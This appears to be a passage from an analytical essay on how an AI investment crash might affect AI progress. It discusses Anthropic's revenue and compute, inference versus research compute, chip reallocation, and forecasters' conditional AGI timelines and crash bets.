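Anthropic's revenue gives an idea of how much usage grew. Its annual rate was approaching $45 billion in May, according to Epoch AI, and reached about $81 billion at the end of October, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie*. The second figure is about 1.8 times the first, although the two sources may define the rate differently. If Anthropic's prices had fallen by the 60% that Kress mentioned, its customers would have used about 4.5 times as many tokens. But Anthropic put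 its own recent reductions at about 40% per task for one model and 25% for typical work with another, which would mean usage grew to between 2.4 and 3 times its earlier level.

Revenue can be a better guide to compute use than token counts. If a company doubles its efficiency, halves its price and sells twice as many tokens, its revenue and compute use both stay the same. Anthropic claims it kept its margins when it made the two price cuts. If its margins stayed level overall, serving its customers took about 80% more compute in October than in May.

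Margins don't always stay level, though. Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold while its serving costs grew only 2.3-fold. Rolfes, an analyst quoted in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, thinks Anthropic can cope with falling prices if usage grows faster than prices decline. That would protect Anthropic's revenue, but it would keep the chips busy only if usage also grew faster than efficiency.

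Token counts are even harder to interpret. *Analytic next-to-leading-order helicity cross sections for vector-boson production at finite transverse momentum* (2026), a physics paper, includes a bill for the AI models used in the work. Rereading stored conversations accounted for 97% of the input tokens. Providers charge much less for these tokens because the chips don't have to process the text from scratch. The project cost about $18,000 at list prices, and would have cost about $100,000 without this discount. A rise in reread tokens therefore adds far less demand for compute than the count suggests.

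None of these figures measures elasticity, because customers also had better models and new uses for them. According to figures cited by Alderson, agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, use about four times as many tokens as ordinary chat, and groups of agents use about 15 times as many. A company that switches from chat to agents uses more tokens even if the price stays the same.

More direct evidence suggests that demand is not very elastic. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on the model marketplace OpenRouter, finds that demand is inelastic overall, although some very cheap models attracted so many new uses that total consumption rose. This evidence is limited because expensive models are often better, which may be why customers stay with them. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) also judges enterprise software to be less sensitive to price than independent developers,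 but does not measure the difference.

If these studies are right, price cuts alone would not put many extra chips to use. Usage grew in 2026 largely because models improved and people found new uses for them, and a crash could slow both.

### Lenders or customers

In a credit-led crash, companies can't borrow to buy more chips, but customers keep paying. Inference then uses the existing chips and brings in money for research. If demand keeps growing while the supply of chips doesn't, chip rents could rise, in which case the crash would leave no cheap compute.

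Research could still lose chips to customers. Suppose a laboratory has 100 chips and uses half of them for inference. If usage doubles and each chip produces 1.5 times as many tokens, inference will need 67 chips, which leaves 33 for research. By the formula from the AI Futures Model, progress would be about 1.4 times slower than if research had kept its 50 chips. The laboratory could avoid this by raising its prices, and inelastic demand would help because most customers would stay.

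In a demand-led crash, customers use AI less or refuse to pay as much for it. This could happen quickly because many of Anthropic's customers pay by the token (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*), so their bills fall as soon as they use less. Much of Anthropic's growth has come from existing customers, who could cut back without leaving. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much.

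Researchers might have more chips in the first months of such a crash. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments whether or not it uses their chips. Suppose a laboratory uses 50 chips to serve customers and 50 for research. If customer usage falls by 40%, 20 chips become idle. Returning them would save no money under a contract with minimum payments, so the laboratory may as well give them to its researchers, who would then have 70.

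That would last only as long as the laboratory could pay. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before its share sale (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). It has promised to pay $70.7 billion for purchases and leases in the year to September 2027, and the payments rise after that (Observer, *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*, 2026). Even with no revenue, it could cover these payments for more than a year, though it would also have to pay its staff.

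Some chips would return to the market sooner. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, but after early 2027 either side can end it with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic ended the contract because it had lost customers, SpaceX would have to find another tenant when demand from other companies was also weak. Rents would fall, and outside researchers would have their best chance of getting cheap compute.

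A crash in demand for AI can cause a crash in financing, and vice versa. Epoch AI explains that lenders finance chips for Anthropic because they expect it to make long-term payments, with suppliers covering part of the risk. If customers stopped paying Anthropic, those lenders would have good reason to withdraw. Tight credit could also reduce demand if AI start-ups that buy tokens with investors' money run out of funds.

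Alderson adds another possible cause, a breakthrough in efficiency, which would be better for research. If a new method let each chip serve ten times as many customers, the industry could have too many chips even if nobody used AI less. Laboratories would keep their revenue and could move the spare chips to research. Whether investment in new chips recovered would depend on how much usage grew at the lower price.

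### Moving chips between training and inference

Most AI chips can both train models and run them. Google's TPUs do both, as do Amazon's Trainium chips, despite their name. Anthropic uses Amazon as its main training provider and is expanding inference there. Some specialized chips are less flexible. Groq, for example, designed its chips for inference.

For inference, a chip's memory and network matter more than whether it is labeled a training or an inference chip. A model generates text one token at a time, and the chip has to read large parts of the model from memory for each token, so fast memory can matter more than fast arithmetic. Serving also doesn't require the single huge network that a frontier training run does, because different copies of the model can answer different customers.

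Turning a training cluster over to inference is therefore easier than the reverse. A laboratory can divide a cluster of 100,000 chips into many small groups that each run a copy of a model, but scattered chips are much harder to combine for training. Laboratories also can't freely reassign the chips that cloud companies use to offer their models. Epoch AI estimates that these chips made up roughly a tenth of Anthropic's compute in 2025.

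Reinforcement learning is an important exception, because much of it consists of inference. A model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the system adjusts the first model to make successful behavior more likely. Generating the attempts takes the same kind of computation as answering customers' queries. For this reason, Denain and Wu assume that reinforcement learning uses a smaller share of a chip's peak speed than ordinary training does.

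A laboratory can therefore split the work. Scattered inference chips generate the attempts and send the text and scores to a smaller, well-connected cluster, which updates the model and sends back a new copy. For a model of Llama 3's size, sending the copy over the link in the earlier example takes about a minute. If a round of attempts takes 20 minutes, waiting for the copy wastes only about 5% of the time. The inference chips can also keep working with the old copy while the new one arrives, though training may suffer if the copies become too outdated.

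Laboratories can also do some research on inference chips when customer demand is low. Suppose a laboratory needs 100,000 chips when its customers are busiest but only 60,000 on average. An average of 40,000 chips would then be free to generate attempts at training problems, write training data or run AI research agents. Even if inference used every chip at peak hours, research would still have a large amount of compute, but mostly for this kind of work. The laboratory could not use the spare hours to pretrain a new frontier model.

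### Whether inference can pay for research

Inference could absorb the compute without stopping research if customers pay enough. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had $10.7 billion, or about 66% of its revenue, left after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. It spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for research and internal use. After salaries and other expenses, it had a small operating loss, but Mowshowitz reports positive cash flow of $3.9 billion.

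*How long do AI companies have to achieve significant capability gains*, an online discussion, estimates how much compute an AI company could pay for from its revenue. One gigawatt of data-center capacity costs $10–15 billion a year to use, so a company earning about $100 billion a year might afford 5 gigawatts for training and inference together. Frontier training would slow, because on the current trend a single training system would need 5 gigawatts by 2028.

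Compute took 58% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). At October's revenue, that share is $47 billion a year, enough for roughly 3 to 5 gigawatts at the same prices. Anthropic's customers alone could therefore pay for at least twice the 1.4 gigawatts that OpenAI estimated it had at the end of 2025. But some outside forecasts cited by Epoch AI give Anthropic 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, and it might have to give up part of that.

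OpenAI has less financial room. It planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, as much as it would earn in a year at November's rate. Without outside money, it would have to cut compute to pay its staff, and it would be tempted to take the cut from research because inference brings in revenue immediately.

Competition limits such cuts. Anthropic warns in its filing that its success depends largely on developing the most capable models, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A laboratory that used nearly all its chips to serve customers could lose those customers to a better model within a year. The pressure would be weaker if every laboratory cut research at the same time. Revenue could then sustain progress, but R&D compute would no longer grow as it did when investors funded larger chip purchases each year.

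### Signs that inference is taking over

The clearest sign of absorption would be a rise in the share of compute that serves customers while a laboratory's total compute stayed level. At Anthropic, that share was 27% in the first half of 2026. If total compute were also growing, the share could rise without research losing any chips. GPU-hours would be a better measure than spending, which also changes with prices. Anthropic bought about half of its third-quarter compute at higher short-term prices and expects to buy more that way, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*.

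Token prices and chip rents would help identify the cause. If laboratories were moving research chips to inference, token prices might fall without any gain in efficiency, while usage rose and chip rents held steady. If customers were leaving, usage and rents would fall along with token prices. Laboratories would also have to report the compute they use for reinforcement learning, research agents and serving customers separately, because all three involve generating text.

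## What forecasters and commentators expect

People who expect AI progress to survive a crash usually assume that some rich company or government would keep paying for it. Those who expect a slowdown doubt this, or doubt that better software could make up for the missing chips. Few of them give dates.

### Would the richest companies carry on?

Todd thinks a large and lasting cut in compute investment would slow AI progress a lot while it lasted, which assumes that software progress could not make up for the lost compute. He also claims that share prices could crash without such a cut. This assumes that hyperscalers would keep paying for compute, and the spread of debt has made him less sure of it.

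The economist Paul Krugman wrote in *After the Bubble Bursts* that hyperscaler shares had fallen 27% from their peak by November 2026. The companies were still increasing their investment, as Todd had thought possible. But they had committed to much of this spending before the fall, so their decisions during 2027 will be a better test of whether investment can keep growing after share prices drop.

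One of Todd's readers had worried that less investment would lead to weaker models, which would then attract even less investment. The reader became less worried after Todd pointed out how many chips were already on order, since investors might return before those chips ran out. But Krugman expects a burst AI bubble to cause a recession, followed by several years of high unemployment. If investors stayed away for four years, the chips on order would cover only about half of that time.

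An early crash would probably do less financial damage than a late one. Google or Meta could pay for several gigawatts of AI computing from other income, and so could a laboratory with enough revenue. Laboratories would need much more debt to continue the recent growth trend beyond that scale, so a later crash would hurt more lenders. But an early crash could slow AI progress more. In the AI Futures Model, a freeze in 2027 causes a much longer delay than one in 2029, because AI does more of the research by 2029.

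Rich backers might also rescue individual laboratories. Several commenters suggested this in response to *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, a LessWrong post by Remmelt (2025). One of them, Mitchell Porter, expected Microsoft to bail out OpenAI and Amazon to bail out Anthropic, and thought Google was rich enough to support itself. Another compared AI to the space company that Jeff Bezos funded without expecting a profit. Remmelt replied by asking for any other example of more than $600 billion a year going into interesting research without much hope of profit. Both sides have a point, because keeping a laboratory open costs far less than expanding its compute every year, so a rescued laboratory could survive and still progress much more slowly.

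In *Bubble Politics*, the AI policy writer Leicht is more optimistic about progress. Leicht argues that many AI investments can't all succeed because they depend on conflicting outcomes. Some investors are betting that a few countries will run AI for the whole world, others that every country will build its own data centers. Once one outcome looks likely, the losing investments collapse and nervous investors sell. Leicht thinks the leading developers depend less on any particular outcome. They would lose some compute and staff, but many of their researchers care more about the work than the pay, and the money for the next few years of building is mostly committed.

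He adds that "all the compute to build “AGI” is already in the pipeline", though he qualifies this with "arguably". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do nearly all mental work as well as people. If he is right, progress towards AGI won't need more compute once the current orders arrive, and the remaining improvements would have to come from software. But nobody knows how much compute AGI needs, and some of the companies that made these commitments have yet to find the money.

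Leicht expects most of the damage to fall on AI policy. Experts who earned their reputations by predicting fast progress would lose credibility, and politicians would find it easier to dismiss warnings about catastrophic risks. Opponents of data centers and of government support for AI would also gain influence. But Leicht also says that AI's growth relies on government support, so construction would slow too if politicians stopped helping companies get permits and power.

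### Cheap chips and researchers with time to think

In another comment under Remmelt's post, Vladimir Nesov argued that a slowdown would mainly hurt cloud companies. A laboratory can cut its research and training at short notice, while the data centers that serve customers need years of use to pay for themselves. The resulting oversupply would make compute cheap, so laboratories might save about as much on rent as they lost in funding.

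Remmelt agreed, and the implications worried him because he wants to restrict AI development. He thought cheap compute would remain available to the remaining research teams for at least three years. Many researchers would by then have concluded that training ever larger transformers on internet text was a dead end. Without pressure from investors, they might invent designs that need less compute and data.

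This scenario relies more on software than Todd's or Leicht's because it needs a new kind of AI, not just better versions of the present one. Somebody would also have to pay the researchers and the running costs. The evidence from the history of research funding is mixed. The second AI winter may have helped neural networks, but investors tend to back unusual ideas in booms.

Remmelt's premise is also weaker now than when he wrote in April 2025, because time horizons have risen steeply since then. If a credit crisis cut researchers' funding after such gains, they would have little reason to abandon the methods that produced the gains. They would have more reason if the crash happened because the models had stopped improving.

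Transformer says that an investor or company that believed in AGI and had enough money could buy compute at "cents on the dollar" and perhaps speed up its own research. But if more conventional investors left at the same time, it says, AGI would probably arrive later overall. Carlota Perez, who studies technology and economic development at University College London, told Transformer that AI data centers are like expensive steel plants. Railways opened up new markets, whereas a steel plant only adds production capacity. That is a good reason not to expect data centers to benefit the whole economy as railways did, although AI laboratories do need the capacity they add.

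### China and public money

*How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025), a commentary from the British policy institute Chatham House, argues that China would gain from an American crash in the long term. American companies would raise prices and seek military contracts, as Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI had already begun to do. Chinese developers have state money as well as private capital, and they favor smaller, cheaper models that anyone can download. They could therefore win customers that American companies had neglected, especially in developing countries. Once those customers had built Chinese models into their systems, switching would be expensive.

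Chatham House assumes that language models are reaching a plateau, but the rise in their time horizons since then contradicts this. A crash could still happen for another reason, and Chinese state funding might continue through it. However, it isn't clear that Chinese AI companies are well protected from a crash of their own. Tom's Guide's *I asked 4 AI chatbots when the AI bubble will burst* briefly mentions a crash in China's AI sector that wiped out $480 billion, but this is weak evidence because the article gives no details and government funding can continue after share prices fall.

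Cheap Chinese models could become the standard in much of the world without making the most advanced AI more capable. To do that, Chinese laboratories would need large numbers of advanced chips, and Chatham House thinks Washington might respond to a crash by tightening its export controls. A crash in the United States could help China much more directly if American export rules let Chinese companies buy the chips of bankrupt neoclouds.

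No government is likely to replace all the private money. A commenter under Remmelt's post noted that $600 billion a year is more than half of the American military budget. Running existing chips is far cheaper. At the earlier estimate of $38 million a year for 10,000 H100s, running a million would cost a government $3.8 billion a year. Public money could keep a lot of research going, but it probably couldn't keep compute growing at its recent pace.

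### Lost money and bad news

In *AI stocks could crash*, a post from 2024, Todd mentions two reasons a crash would give forecasters to expect advanced AI later. Laboratories would have less money, which would slow their work. Investors might also have left because AI had turned out to be less useful than they hoped, in which case progress might have been slow even with full funding.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to be easy and arrive in 2030 or to be hard and arrive in 2040, so the average date is 2035. The forecaster puts the chance of a crash at 20% if AGI is easy and 40% if it is hard, because disappointing products drive investors away. If a crash happens, the hard case becomes twice as likely as the easy one, and the average date moves back by 20 months. If the loss of funding also delays AGI by two years in either case, the average date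 moves back by three years and eight months in total.

A forecaster who treated this as a single effect would make mistakes later. If a government immediately replaced the lost money, the two-year delay would disappear, but the 20 months would remain because AGI would still look harder than before. If higher interest rates had caused the crash, and were equally likely in both cases, the crash would not be evidence about AGI and only the two years would apply. A forecaster who had already moved the date later because of disappointing models shouldn't count the same bad news again when investors react to it.

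If models stopped improving, investors left and progress stayed slow, historians could similarly mistake the crash for the cause of a slowdown that had begun before it. The order of events would help to identify the cause. If progress slowed across the industry within weeks of a crash, while compute was still growing, the slowdown would probably have another cause.

Investors disagree about what would trigger a crash. According to a summary on the Chinese site Huxiu, the investor Ruchir Sharma argued in an October 2026 essay for *Foreign Affairs* that rising long-term interest rates could burst the bubble. He thinks the technology is real and expects a few survivors to keep advancing it, though productivity gains might take decades. A crash caused by rising rates would be little evidence against AI, whereas falling revenue at several laboratories while credit was still easy would be much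 stronger evidence.

*How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a comment in an online discussion, argues that a crash would be strong evidence against AGI arriving soon, while heavy investment is only weak evidence for it. It compares this to chess. A computer that couldn't play chess would be a strong sign that AGI was far off, but IBM's Deep Blue played well in 1996 and AGI didn't follow. On this view, investors are not counting on AGI, so AI could meet their expectations while AGI remained far off. If AI failed to meet them, AGI would presumably be even further away.

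The comparison with chess works only if a crash means that AI has failed to be useful, but a crash could also happen because useful AI earned its investors too little. Krugman doubts that the companies investing in AI can capture enough of its benefits, even if those benefits are large. Competition could leave most of the value with customers, much as British railways made the country richer while their shareholders lost money.

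Prominent forecasters also do not base their predictions on investment alone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, treats investment as a sign of what the industry believes, but warns that markets can be irrational. It notes that in late 2025, when investment was still rising, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his estimate for the arrival of AGI from around 2027 to around 2030.

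### Dates with and without a crash

Forecasters seem not to have published dates for AGI both with and without an investment crash. Transformer observed in 2025 that almost none of the existing forecasts allowed for a slowdown in investment. The closest substitutes assume a fall in share prices or slower growth in compute:

| Forecast | Condition | Date without it | Date with it |
|---|---|---|---|
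| Todd, transformative AI | AI shares fall by half | Not given | Perhaps a couple of years later |
| Whitfill and colleagues, one-month tasks at 50% reliability | Compute growth slows as OpenAI projected | 2029 | 2033 |
| AI Futures Model, fully automated coding | Compute stops growing in 2027 | 2030 | 2039 |
| AI Futures Model, fully automated coding | Compute stops growing in 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |

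These delays aren't comparable, because the forecasts concern different achievements. Todd's figure is a rough personal guess that presumably includes the effects of bad news as well as lost money. The other three estimates cover only the effect of compute.

Whitfill and colleagues have also published an online calculator that turns any path of compute spending into a forecast of time horizons. It would be a poor guide to a crash because its formula makes the horizon shrink if compute falls, even though a company could keep using its best model. It also assumes that computing per dollar will keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate, but a crash could slow that improvement by cutting chip makers' revenue.

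The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* forecasts when AGI will arrive, but doesn't make the forecast conditional on investment. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert on its panel gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree such a system exists before 2100. If so, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

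The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* also includes the panel's forecasts of technology companies' valuations and the construction of very large data centers. The panel answered these questions separately, so the answers can't show how much an expert would change their forecast for the date of AGI if construction stopped.

An ordinary forecast may already allow for some chance of a crash. If a forecaster expects AGI in 2035 without a crash and in 2040 with one, and puts the chance of a crash at 40%, the average date is 2037. Learning that a crash has happened should then add three years to the forecast, not five. Some forecasters also expect compute growth to slow for other reasons. Epoch AI, for example, assumes that every tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds a year to the time it takes to expand further.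 On that assumption, one very large cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030, even without a crash.

Bets on whether a crash will happen are easier to find, but their definitions of a crash vary widely. Manifold's *Will the AI bubble pop by X date?* requires a fund of seven large American technology companies to fall by at least 35% within ten trading days. In a copy from May 2026, traders gave this a 20% chance of happening by the end of 2026 and a 41% chance by the end of 2027. A fund that lost 20% a month for three months would fall by almost half but might never meet that condition.

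In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus define a crash by revenue. Remmelt receives $25,000 if there is a crash by the end of 2026 and pays $5,000 if there isn't, which implies about a 17% chance of a crash. Two of these three things have to happen: OpenAI's annual revenue is below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's is below $400 million, and Nvidia's data-center revenue is below $8.5 billion in a quarter. Remmelt is almost certain to lose. But Nvidia's data-center revenue could now fall by 90% and still be above its threshold, so the bet could fail to count a severe investment crash.

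In an April 2025 comment under Remmelt's earlier post, Knight Lee gave a 50% chance that spending on AI research would halve at some point before AGI. Spending would have to fall below $300 billion a year, measured from the $600 billion used in that discussion. Knight Lee did not say how much this would delay AGI.
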